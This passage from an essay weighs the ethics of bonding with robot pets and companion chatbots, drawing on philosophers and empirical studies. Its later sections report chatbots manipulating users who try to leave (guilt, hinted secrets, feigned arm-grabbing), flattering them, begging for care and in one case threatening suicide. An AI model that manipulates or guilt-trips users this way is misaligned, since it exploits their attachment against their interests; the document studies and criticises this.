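Khan and Blagrove also suggest that owners could become dependent on a robot without noticing, even if they truthfully report enjoying its company. If a companion regularly calms someone, the person's body may come to rely on its presence, so that losing it would disturb their sleep or raise their stress levels. The theory is plausible for close human relationships, but Khan and Blagrove acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that a person both prefers one particular robot and has a bodily response that depends on it.

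They think such dependence can be harmless and that competent adults may choose it. They do not argue for a ban, and they think the right response is to keep the robot available. Their procedure identifies the kind of bond but does not determine whether it is good for the person.

### Four tests for dependence

The definition of dependence given at the start suggests four practical tests: whether owners are unable to stop using the robot, whether they have lost friendships, whether their daily life is impaired, and whether a company can take advantage of them. Being unable to stop is necessary for dependence but not enough, since plenty of people would struggle to give up their glasses. At least one of the other three must also be true.

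#### Can the person stop?

Most people who try a robot pet seem able to stop easily. Students grew bored with the desktop robot Eilik within days, and Sony expected its foster programme to receive neglected Aibos. Even Paul Wallingford kept his four Aibos switched off much of the time, which an owner can't do with a real dog.

Owners who waited months for a repair are more doubtful cases. They clearly didn't want to give up their robots, but that is different from trying to stop using them and failing. None of the reports here describe owners who wanted to use Aibo less and couldn't. By this test, robot-dog owners in general do not look dependent, though a strongly attached minority might.

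#### Does the robot crowd out people?

The available evidence leans against the idea that robot dogs make their owners dependent. Owners in Japan meet for coffee and hold birthday parties for their robots, and care-home residents talk more when a robot is in the room. But researchers who meet owners at conventions see only those who choose to attend. An owner who has stopped seeing friends because Aibo is easier company would be much harder to find.

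A better test would record how often people see friends and family before they buy a robot pet and again a year later. It would also follow a similar group without robots, because people may buy one when their social life is already shrinking. Until someone does this, the effect on the typical owner is unknown.

#### Does losing the robot impair daily life?

Loss has upset owners, but that is normal after losing something one loves. Impairment would mean something like being unable to work, sleep or eat properly for weeks. The closest example among Aibo owners is Yachi, the fan left "in a daze" by Sony's 2026 announcement, but we can't tell from one post how Yachi was coping a month later.

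Some owners show distress, but there is no good evidence of lasting impairment. A study that followed owners after their robots broke for good would help show whether the distress lasts, especially if it also followed people whose dogs had died. If the robot owners recovered faster, that would count in the robots' favour.

#### Can the maker exploit the bond?

The current Aibo makes its owner dependent on Sony. The robot needs Sony's cloud plan to keep developing, and no other company can supply the same robot with the same history. Khan and Blagrove's question about preferring one particular robot therefore matters commercially. An owner who wants only her own Aibo can't switch to a cheaper robot dog, as someone happy with any robot dog could, so she has to accept Sony's terms or lose part of what makes the robot hers.

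The owners of the 1999–2006 models were less exposed, since Sony could refuse to repair their robots but couldn't charge them a monthly fee to keep the same personality. This shows that Sony could exploit owners, not that it has, though future managers under pressure to make money might be less restrained.

Owners who would find it very hard to give up their Aibo are therefore dependent on Sony, but nobody knows how many there are. Researchers could ask subscribers what they would do if the price doubled, though Sony's cancellation records after any price rise would be better evidence.

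## Is it wrong to build a machine that only seems to care?

A robot pet could be wrong to sell even if it doesn't affect its owner's sleep, friendships or finances. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks it is wrong to make robot pets as companions because he believes they comfort people by deceiving them. Other critics worry about who controls the robot, or that relatives might visit a grandmother less often once she has a robot seal. These objections need separate answers, because an owner who isn't deceived can still be overcharged or neglected.

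### Does a robot pet deceive its owner?

Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

1. Most of the benefit of a robot pet depends on mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal.
2. People have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. The duty is weak, but it applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
3. It is wrong to make a product with the intention, or the foreseeable result, of encouraging such a delusion.
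4. Therefore it is wrong to make robot pets as companions.

Sparrow judges owners less harshly than makers. He thinks an owner who finds happiness with a robot may be foolish or misguided, but that "unethical" is probably too dramatic a word. He also accepts robot dogs as entertainment, and accepts giving one to an ageing relative as one might give a television or a spinning top. But he thinks the giver does wrong by hoping or expecting that the relative will treat it as a real pet.

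#### Owners who know it is a robot

Sparrow bases the first premise on the idea that affection between companions is mutual. A dog can share a walk with somebody because it has experiences of its own, which a robot lacks. He infers that people could love a robot as they love a dog only if they believed the robot loved them back.

Forum posts and interviews show that most adult owners know their robot pet doesn't care about them. Sparrow expected this. He wrote that people would be well aware "at a conscious level" that their pet was a robot, and argued that their mistaken belief was subconscious. Owners could then still be deceived, but this is very hard to test because the only evidence for the subconscious belief is the affection it is supposed to explain.

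Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, describes a test case in *Alone Together* (2011). A professor in his mid-fifties, whom she calls Gordon, kept a talking diet-coach robot at home for six weeks. When its inventor, Cory Kidd, gave him a questionnaire, Gordon objected to being asked whether the robot was "sincere", because the question made no sense for a machine. Later in the conversation he admitted that he had named the robot Ingrid and moved it to a bedroom so that they could talk in private. Perhaps he liked talking to the robot and was embarrassed about it. That explanation is simpler than the one Sparrow could give, which is that the move to the bedroom revealed what Gordon really believed.

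Children can still want a robot's attention after an expert has shown them how it works. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), Turkle describes 30 children, aged 5 to 13, who met a humanoid robot called Cog. One of its developers spent about half an hour showing each child how it tracked eyes and copied movements, and presented Cog as just a long list of instructions scrolling up a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again.

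Turkle's result shows that the response persists after an explanation, but not that the children still believed something false. Similarly, two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length.

The assumption that love requires believing you are loved back is also doubtful. People love others who don't love them, and they go on loving the dead. Sparrow could answer that these people can at least feel, or once could. Turkle similarly writes that people can disappoint us because they have a "genuine potential" to respond, which a robot lacks. But this would show only that love for a robot is misplaced, not that the owner is mistaken about the facts, as the first premise requires.

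#### Fiction and play

In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compares emotional robots to a children's film in which a rabbit talks and has feelings, which nobody objects to. He adds that most people accept emotional involvement with game characters that only look alive. Viewers can cry over a cartoon rabbit without being deluded, so it is hard to see why fondness for a robot dog should require a delusion.

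Robots may be harder than other toys for children to recognize as make-believe, though. Noel and Amanda Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, explain why in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010). A child supplies a teddy bear's voice and so controls the game. A puppet moves without the child's help, but a child left alone with it soon discovers that someone else was moving it. A robot keeps going when nobody else is in the room, so a small child has less reason to see it as "let's pretend".

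This difference matters more for a three-year-old than for an adult, who is reminded that the robot is a machine when charging it, paying for its subscription and sending it away for repairs. The amusement at the Kofukuji memorial services also suggests that some adults enjoy the pretence without being fooled by it.

Sparrow has since treated robots more like fiction. In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, he argues that it is unethical to enjoy representations of unethical behaviour, but that "kind" treatment of a robot does not reflect well on anyone's character. An owner can easily accept this, since few people stroke an Aibo to be admired.

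#### The duty to see the world accurately

Coeckelbergh also attacks the second premise, partly by denying a sharp line between how things are and how they appear. A robot dog appears as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to call one appearance more real. This reply proves too much. If it were right, nobody could complain about an advertisement promising that Aibo has "real emotions", since Aibo presumably appeared to some people to have them.

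His better reply is to ask whether it is always relevant to tell someone who loves a robot that it is only a machine. It would be relevant if the robot had led that person to reject all human contact, which he expects to be rare. In ordinary cases it is hard to see what the reminder would achieve.

Sparrow defends the importance of accuracy by imagining that we could connect our grandparents to a virtual-reality machine that convinced them they were going to dances and skiing downhill while they lay in a drab room in a nursing home. He expects few people to find this acceptable, even if the grandparents agreed to it, and concludes that illusory experiences count for nothing in a human life.

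Many people would share his discomfort about the machine, which replaces the grandparents' whole life and hides the drab room from them. But a robot dog sits in the room with its owner, who can still see the room and complain about it.

Sparrow's argument therefore fails against robot pets in general, because most adult owners don't seem to hold the false belief it depends on. It works much better against a seller who claims that a robot has feelings. It may also apply when somebody gives a robot to a person with dementia, who might take it for an animal. But it would be odd to accuse that person of breaching a duty to see the world accurately, since illness may have made that impossible. Whoever gives them the robot is responsible and would have to weigh the deception against the comfort it brings. In *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care*, Coeckelbergh criticises the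 assumption that deception in care is always wrong, and he thinks most people accept some well-meant deception in such cases.

### Can someone exploit a bond without deceiving anyone?

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz has a different worry, which he sets out in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*:

1. People form bonds with robots that the robots cannot return.
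2. Such a bond gives whoever controls the robot a way to influence its owner.
3. Between people, empathy and guilt often prevent one person from exploiting another's affection, but a robot feels neither.
4. Therefore one-sided bonds leave owners open to exploitation.

None of these premises depends on what the owner believes. An owner could know exactly how an Aibo works, expect no love from it, and still pay a lot to keep it. The replies to Sparrow about self-knowledge, fiction and play therefore don't answer Scheutz.

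Kate Darling, who studies robot ethics and policy at MIT, makes the same point using real dogs in *On what emotional attachment to robots might mean for the future* (Literary Hub, 2021), an extract from her book *The New Breed*. In Victorian times, thieves made good money by kidnapping dogs and holding them for ransom. The owners who paid had no illusions about their dogs, and did so because they loved them and someone else had control of them.

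Scheutz gives the example of a hacker who takes over a personal robot and has it recommend products to its owner. Aibo mostly barks, so it would be poorly suited to this, but Sony can more simply charge owners to keep the robot as it is. Darling asks whether Sony will base its subscription price on what its servers cost or on what households will pay to keep their companion "alive". She also describes a scene imagined by the legal scholar Woody Hartzog, in which a family's beloved robot vacuum cleaner looks up with big, sad eyes and asks for a software upgrade.

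Scheutz's third premise needs revising, though the argument works just as well with the change. Like any machine, a robot feels no guilt, but the hacker or the manager who sets the price is as capable of guilt as anyone else. The difference may be distance, since a manager who raises the price of a robot's memories never meets the owner, whereas a friend who takes advantage of your affection has to face you afterwards.

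The best reply is that people exploit nearly every kind of love. Darling notes that wedding photographers charge more than other event photographers, and that Americans spend $29 billion a year on veterinary care. Nobody concludes that people should love their dogs less. Adults also sometimes choose to let a product manipulate them. An early Fitbit activity tracker displayed a flower that grew as the wearer walked further, and people who wanted more exercise may have welcomed the encouragement.

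That reply shows that Scheutz's argument doesn't prove the bond itself is wrong, but the danger remains. Darling, who is far from hostile to social robots, takes it seriously. She thinks that even people who fully understand what is happening might be willing to go bankrupt over a robot, and she doesn't trust the free market to prevent it. She blames the technology less than a society that puts corporate gain ahead of human flourishing.

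Scheutz goes much further when he warns that social robots could "completely destroy human societies", and nothing known about robot pets comes close to supporting that. He proposes building robots that can have feelings about themselves and others, so that the bond would no longer be one-sided. This is a strange remedy, because a company could still raise the subscription price of a robot with feelings, and its owner would have even more reason to pay. Scheutz also co-wrote a more moderate later paper, Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues' *Examining attachment to robots* (2022), which recommends trying to keep the benefits of attachment while reducing the risks.

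### Could robot company become an excuse for neglect?

Turkle and the Sharkeys are concerned with the people around the robot's user as well as the user. Their arguments differ in detail, but they have this much in common:

1. Families and societies owe old people and young children the company and care of other people.
2. A robot can act as if it cares, but it doesn't mind what happens to anyone.
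3. If a robot keeps someone content, other people will find it easier to give that person less of their time, and may come to expect less of one another.
4. Therefore robot companions put human care at risk.

The first premise is a moral claim, and someone can accept it without believing that robots have ever reduced anybody's care. The third is a prediction about behaviour, which could be false even if the moral claim is right.

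#### The moral claim

Turkle distinguishes between taking care *of* someone and caring *about* them. At a 2005 symposium called "Caring Machines", a doctor told her that a computer that talks to you when you are lonely is a caring computer, just like a machine that cuts your toenails. That is reasonable for toenails, since people only want them clean and short. But a lonely person may want to matter to somebody, and a robot can't provide that however well it behaves.

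She describes two brothers who disagreed about buying the robot seal Paro for their 94-year-old mother. Her husband of seventy years had died five months earlier, and so had most of her friends. The elder brother thought their mother was depressed and that the robot was worth the money. The younger said she had a right to be sad and needed to be with people who had suffered similar losses. He might be right even if Paro would have cheered her up. But their mother could have had both the robot and the company, and nobody seems to have asked her what she wanted.

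A former colleague of Turkle's, whom she calls Richard, gives a more surprising reason to value people. A car accident had left him severely disabled, and some of the staff at his rehabilitation centre hurt him on purpose. One dragged him by his tubes. "A robot would never do that," he said, but he still preferred the person because she "had a story" that he could find out about. Others in his position might reasonably choose the robot, but his view shows that some people value human contact for more than comfort.

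The moral claim is convincing, but it is mostly a criticism of relatives, managers and governments. A son who leaves his mother alone for months has failed her whether she has a Paro or a television.

#### The prediction

The evidence that robots cause neglect is much weaker. Turkle met Tim, a 53-year-old man whose mother used to sit all day in a smoky room staring at a wall. He was grateful for Paro because it made it "easier to walk out that door". Turkle asks whether robots will "cure conscience". But Tim was visiting his mother several times a week, and Turkle doesn't report that he came less often once she had the robot, even if he felt less guilty about leaving.

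Turkle's most disturbing case is Edna, an 82-year-old whose two-year-old great-granddaughter, Amy, was visiting. Turkle's team gave Edna a My Real Baby, a robot doll designed to cry, laugh and ask for care. For most of the next hour, Edna fed and comforted the doll and ignored the child. When Amy offered her a cookie, Edna told her to keep her voice down because the baby was sleeping. Yet Edna also called the doll "only a mechanical thing" and said she wouldn't want one at home.

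Edna's behaviour shows that a robot can draw someone's attention away from a real child. But the researchers had brought her an unfamiliar gadget during a family visit and stayed to watch her use it. Nobody knows whether she would still have ignored Amy once she was used to the robot and the observers.

Turkle also reports evidence on the other side. She found that most of the older people in her studies, when given the choice, preferred talking to a researcher over spending time with a robot. Some seemed to put up with Paro because a charming research assistant came with it. This suggests that their standards for company hadn't fallen very far, although a short-staffed care home may not offer them that choice.

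The Sharkeys object to robots providing regular or near-exclusive care for children, but not to robots as toys. They quote online reviews of a Hello Kitty robot by parents who seemed delighted that it had replaced them. One wrote that her son now called it "Kitty Mommy" and hardly talked to her. The Sharkeys say they couldn't authenticate the reviews, and some read like jokes. The marketing is better evidence. The robot's website recommended it for people without much time to stay with their child, so the seller was openly offering it as a substitute for a parent.

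People who predict neglect often don't consider what might prevent it. In *The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care*, Prescott criticises an earlier paper on aged care by Robert and Linda Sparrow for this, calling their argument a slippery slope. He says that anyone imagining the worst outcome should also consider what could stop it. Minimum staffing levels would be one example. Robots also take up staff time. In 2009 Paro's inventor announced that Denmark had ordered 1,000 of the robot seals for its care homes. In *The Woman with the Dog* (2024), Felding and colleagues found that pet robots in Danish nursing homes needed "care and tinkering" and couldn't relieve an overstretched care system on their own.

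A manager who hoped to replace a nurse with the robot seal Paro would probably be disappointed, but could still cut the nurse's job before finding out. In some trials, residents talked more when Paro was in the room, but those trials didn't measure staffing, so they don't show whether homes that use Paro cut nursing jobs.

Turkle's broader claim, that people may come to expect less of one another, is even harder to test. At a museum in 2005, she asked visitors whether it mattered that a motionless Galápagos turtle was alive. Several children thought a robot would have done just as well, but they may only have meant that the turtle was boring. A better test would be to follow children who grow up with robot pets and a similar group who don't, and ask both groups what they expect from a friend.

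### The case for robot companions

Defenders of robot pets also have a moral argument:

1. Comfort is good for the person who feels it, whatever its source.
2. Competent adults may choose comforts that other people find silly.
3. Some adults find comfort in robots without suffering serious harm.
4. Therefore it is not wrong in itself to make such robots or to enjoy them.

Two of the men in Turkle's nursing-home study, Andy and Jonathan, make this argument persuasive, although each had a My Real Baby doll rather than a robot animal. Andy's children no longer visited him. He said seeing the robot when he woke up made him feel as if somebody was watching over him. Jonathan, a retired computer technician, first took his apart with a screwdriver. Later he talked to it about his loneliness, because it wouldn't criticise him, and said this made him less anxious. He kept it in his closet so that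 he could talk to it privately.

A critic would need to be confident to tell either man that his relief was worthless. Coeckelbergh thinks this kind of criticism can be paternalistic, because expert philosophers are telling ordinary people that their experience is an illusion. He says people who give robots to old people for their own good, without asking what they want, need the same kind of justification.

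Both supporters and critics of robot pets can be condescending. At a meeting about Paro, a robot seal, a nurse said her colleagues had worked hard to stop people treating the elderly like children, and complained that the seal was just "a new and fancier teddy bear". The Sharkeys' *Granny and the robots* lists infantilisation among six ethical concerns. A resident who is given a robot seal without asking for one may well feel patronised, but so may a resident who loves hers and overhears a visitor calling it demeaning.

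Coeckelbergh adds that the demand for authentic emotion is culturally narrow. He argues that the idea that feelings should express a true inner self is fairly recent even in the West, and that Buddhist, Taoist and Confucian traditions have no such self at their centre. This is a useful warning against assuming that everyone who is fond of a robot has made the same philosophical mistake. But a recent, local ideal can still be a good one, as religious tolerance is. And companies can overcharge owners whether or not those owners believe in an inner self.

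Sparrow replies to the first premise that if contentment is all that matters, it would be simpler to give lonely old people antidepressants or opiates than to build them complicated robots. Most people would want to know why somebody was lonely before handing out pills, and they should ask the same question before handing out a robot. Turkle believes that Andy would rather have talked to a person but didn't have enough regular visitors, so although his choice was real, he had few alternatives.

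That reply limits the defence without refuting it. The comfort was still good for Andy, and taking the robot away would not have brought his children back. But the defence doesn't excuse his children. It also applies less well to small children and people with severe dementia, who usually haven't chosen the robot and may not understand what it is.

### Which objections apply to every robot pet?

Every robot pet, from a $120 robot cat to the latest Aibo, is open to the criticism that it doesn't care about its owner. In *Social and moral relationships with robotic others?*, Kahn, Freier and colleagues (2004) drew on their studies of Aibo to argue that such relationships are psychologically "impoverished", especially from a moral perspective. That seems right, but a relationship can be limited without being wrong. The limits are a strong reason not to use a robot in place of people, but only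 a weak reason not to own one.

Whether a robot pet is deceptive depends on how it is sold and who uses it. Almost every robot pet imitates feelings, so banning imitation would ban almost all of them. But a company can make a robot that whimpers without advertising that it is sad, and a care home can decide not to give the robot to a resident if the whimpering would frighten or worry them.

Scheutz's objection applies most strongly to robots that someone other than the owner can control after the sale. That includes the current Aibo, but not the 1999 model.

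The objection about neglect applies mainly to people who use a robot to avoid giving their own time. It also applies to the seller when the advertising encourages this, as it did for the Hello Kitty robot.

Suppose a lonely man buys a robot cat. The packaging describes it accurately, there is no subscription, and his daughter visits as often as before. The only remaining objection is that the cat can't love him, which he probably knows.

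## How does bonding with a chatbot differ from bonding with a robot dog?

Suppose the same lonely man downloads a companion chatbot instead of buying a robot cat. He can tell it about his late wife and get an answer, but he can't stroke it. The company behind it can change its personality overnight and may earn more the longer he talks. Any of these differences could make his bond stronger or riskier than one with a robot pet, but researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

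### Words and gestures

An Aibo owner can tell the robot about a bad day at work, but the robot can only respond with gestures such as tilting its head or wagging its tail. A chatbot can ask what happened, take the user's side against a manager, and mention that manager by name a week later.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with companion chatbots, describes how confiding can turn into dependence. People told the chatbot about a problem, received sympathy, and then wrote messages showing they had come to rely on it. One participant was sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". Such conversations are hard to interpret because this person already seemed to lack anyone to talk to, so the isolation may have come before the dependence.

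Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much better test of what friendly language does to people, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They took Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, and found a pattern in its internal activity that goes with "relationship-seeking" language, such as joking, claiming to have feelings, and showing interest in the user. Adding the pattern made the model warmer and subtracting it made the model colder, so they used it to make five versions that differed in warmth. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about personal matters or about government policy.

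On a 100-point scale, people who used the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the cold ones, and felt 10 points better understood. The effect was strongest at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put people off. Across all versions, people were fairly comfortable telling the model personal things, averaging 68 out of 100.

Talking to a warm version for a month also made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, though most participants still didn't believe it. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief. Sparrow's objection about deception fails against most robot pets because their adult owners know that the robot feels nothing. His objection would be stronger against a chatbot that talks about its feelings every day, if this gradually changes what its users believe, as it might.

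Chatbots can also flatter. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this comes partly from training, because developers usually rely on people's ratings of single conversations, and warmth is most appealing early on. In their trial, people initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Aibo's software also repeats whatever earns a stroke, but a robot dog can't tell its owner that her opinions or decisions are right.

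### A companion that changes overnight

A chatbot's maker can change every user's companion at once, whereas Aibos that still worked when Sony ended repairs in 2014 stayed as they were.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company then removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Chatbots that had acted as romantic partners now replied "let's change the subject".

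De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 Reddit posts about Replika from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the app update to 141 per day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Forum moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide-prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

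The change almost certainly caused the surge, since the researchers found nothing similar in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update. It is less clear how much of the surge was grief, because some users were angry at losing a feature they had paid for, and software rather than a clinician classified the emotions in the posts.

To separate grief from annoyance, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they used or loved no longer existed, and to rate how much they would mourn each one from 0 to 100. Replika averaged 64, below a pet at 75 but above every other technology or brand on the list, including a favourite brand (47), car, app and game character. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika, so mourning seems to be separate from disappointment.

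The result concerns only imagined losses among devoted users. The researchers recruited them through Replika's official forums with help from the company's chief executive, and about half regarded their Replika as a romantic partner. The researchers didn't ask about robot pets, so it is unknown whether people would mourn an Aibo more or less than a chatbot.

#### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People can also become attached to a chatbot sold mainly as an assistant. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, an older model that many found warmer. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI let paying customers use GPT-4o again.

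*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from those nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described practical reliance on it, for example in a creative business. Some did both, and about two-thirds did neither. Many people were angry that nobody had given them a choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai notes that people may exaggerate on social media because they are writing for an audience.

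A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. About 15% described people's experiences with GPT-4o, and nearly 10% were about users' rights and how companies should govern AI. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of "a friend of my heart". It also quotes people mourning the model in English, so Japanese culture can't be the whole explanation, as with Aibo.

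The reprieve was temporary, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI set February 2026 as the end of developers' access to GPT-4o. Users had complained that its successors were "cold" and "soulless", but when the researchers tested several generations of the model, they did not find that a loss of empathy explained the difference. Users may have missed a familiar manner more than any measurable empathy. Similarly, an Aibo owner may want her own robot repaired even when a newer one would work better.

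#### Losing something that is still there

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a later comparison of the two events, in which Replika users expressed more sadness than ChatGPT users and more often wrote that their companion's personality had completely disappeared. That makes sense if an app sold as a partner attracts people who want one.

Losing a chatbot also differs from having a robot dog break. Some Replika users described their companions as "lobotomized", because the chatbot had changed but still answered to the same name. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied posts about such endings in five Reddit communities. People who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying repeatedly to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure.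 One married man deleted an app in which he played a prince protected by a female knight, because he was spending more and more time on it. He wrote that he felt "empty", even though he had chosen to stop.

When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, some users held digital funerals, as Aibo owners had for their robots. Lai cites research on the same closure describing other users who tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service. This may have been easier than A-Fun's repairs, since anyone can paste a description of a personality into a new chatbot, while a robot dog with a broken leg motor needs a physical part. It is less clear whether the new chatbot is the same companion.

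### Making money from conversation

Owners of the 1999 Aibo paid Sony upfront, so the company lost nothing if they stopped using the robot. The current Aibo needs a subscription, which gives Sony a reason to keep owners interested, but an owner on a fixed plan pays the same however long she plays with it.

Some companion app companies benefit more directly from long conversations because they show advertisements or sell extras. Replika charged $19.99 a month or $69.96 a year, according to De Freitas and colleagues, but also sold a lifetime subscription for $299.99. A lifetime customer is more like the buyer of an old Aibo, since the company gains little from keeping them talking.

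*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to end a conversation. The researchers held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and the researchers checked whether the reply was manipulative. In some replies, the chatbot tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), hinted at a secret, or pretended to grab the user by the arm.

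Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. The sixth, Flourish, a wellbeing app run as a public benefit corporation, had none.

The zero for Flourish shows that a companion app can politely let people leave. But the audit doesn't prove that the other companies wrote these replies to make money. On Character.ai, for example, users create many of the characters, and a character may be clingy because its creator wanted it to be.

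The researchers then tested whether the replies work. In their main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you… I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
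| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to send more messages in general, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three-quarters of a sample of 250 conversations in which someone had replied, the person repeated that they were leaving.

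An extra minute and a half is not dependence, though it could add up if it happened every night. But people might also learn to ignore the trick or delete the app. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially when the chatbot seemed needy or controlling. So a company that measures success by conversation length could adopt a feature that loses it customers.

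Robot pets can make emotional appeals, as chatbots do. The current Aibo can whimper when left alone, and people in Horstmann's experiment took longer to switch off a robot that begged them not to. The chatbot's advantage is that it can vary its appeals from user to user, such as by offering to share a secret with one and reproaching another.

### Caring for it and being cared for

Much of the pleasure of a robot dog comes from looking after it. People more often turn to a chatbot for sympathy, but some companion chatbots ask for care in return. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions claimed to need the user's care, coaxed them to keep talking and sometimes begged for love, and one threatened suicide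 when its user suggested breaking up.

These are the chatbots' actual words, so they are better evidence than a user's memory of them. But Chen and Hiniker recruited some of their 16 participants by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online, so the sample can't show how common this behaviour is.

#### Are chatbots exaggerated targets for love and care?

De Freitas has built a general theory out of findings like these. In outline:

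1. Psychologists recognise attachment by four signs: people keep close to someone, are distressed by separation, go to them for comfort, and gain the confidence to explore from having them available.
2. Users of AI companions show all four signs.
3. AI companions combine features that people rarely find together, since they seem to understand, never judge, usually agree and are always available. They therefore provoke unusually strong attachment.
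4. AI companions also act as if they were in distress, which triggers a separate urge to give care.
5. Leaving is therefore doubly hard, because the user loses a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need them.

In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 101 Replika users rated their Replika as closer and more supportive than a close friend, though not than a close family member. Khan and Blagrove would not accept this as proof of attachment in the strict sense, because liking, closeness and hours of use don't show that people rely on the chatbot for security. De Freitas says the evidence is thinnest for the fourth sign.

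It seems doubtful that chatbots provoke unusually strong attachment. Even Replika's devoted users expected to mourn a pet more than the chatbot, and felt closer to a family member than to it. De Freitas reports an experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and another in which daily texting with a randomly chosen person worked better than texting with a chatbot. He also cites a 21-day trial with 183 people in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Playing word games was more habit-forming than using the chatbot, which would be surprising if chatbots were an exaggerated target for attachment.

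The best test so far of the caregiving claim also goes against it. In the goodbye experiment, the plainest appeal for care, "I exist solely for you", kept people for the shortest time of the five manipulative replies, and guilt explained none of the effect of any reply. The researchers had thought that people might not feel guilt towards a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier. De Freitas now predicts that such pleas will work better on people who are already attached. That prediction is sensible and somebody should test it on long-term users, but at present the caregiving claim goes beyond the evidence.

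Some users seem to feel protective of chatbots. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a questionnaire about bonds with AI that includes guilt at neglecting the AI and a wish to comfort it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) hypothesizes that a chatbot might harm people by making them feel protective of it.

De Freitas is wrong that AI companions "uniquely" trigger caregiving. His own table lists pets and people as triggering it too, and it omits robot pets, which designers have been building with needs since the 1990s. Boutchia's guilt about her old Aibo was a caregiving reaction. The caregiving half of the theory may therefore fit robot dogs better than chatbots, while the comfort half fits chatbots better.

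### Touch and physical presence

One obvious advantage Aibo has over a chatbot is that it is physically present. Kwan Min Lee and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Are Physically Embodied Social Agents Better Than Disembodied Social Agents?* (2006). Some people met a real Aibo and others met an on-screen version. Those who met the real robot had a stronger sense of being with another social being and rated it more highly. In a second experiment, with a different robot that didn't respond to touch, having a body didn't help and may even have disappointed people.

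Jamy Li's *The Benefit of Being Physically Present* (2015) reviews 33 experiments that compared robots with on-screen agents. People generally found a robot more persuasive and more appealing when it was in the room than when they saw it on a screen. When both were on screen, a robot did no better than an animated character. This suggests sharing a room with the robot matters more than knowing it has a body somewhere.

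*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (2011), by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a robot asked people to help it move some books and at one point indicated that they should throw some in the bin. People were more likely to throw the books away when the robot was physically present than when it appeared by live video.

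Physical presence also seems to matter over several weeks. Cory Kidd compared his diet-coach robot with a computer that gave the same coaching and with a paper diary. In *Robots at Home* (2008), Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal report that people kept recording their meals and exercise longest with the robot, and felt closer to it than others did to the computer.

These experiments have an important weakness as evidence about today's products, because their on-screen agents were nothing like modern chatbots. A body might add a lot to a character that recites scripted advice but much less to one that can talk with a user about their divorce. No study seems to have given some people an Aibo and others a current companion chatbot, then followed both groups for months.

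It is also unclear whether touching a robot affects the body in ways that talking to a chatbot can't. Khan and Blagrove describe how a partner's physical contact can help keep a person's heart rate and temperature steady, as skin-to-skin contact does for a newborn. They don't think researchers can usefully test for this effect with current robots. In one early study, residents' stress hormone levels improved after two Paro robots were introduced to their care home, but the study had no comparison group. The large Australian trial of Paro had good comparison groups but didn't measure stress hormones.

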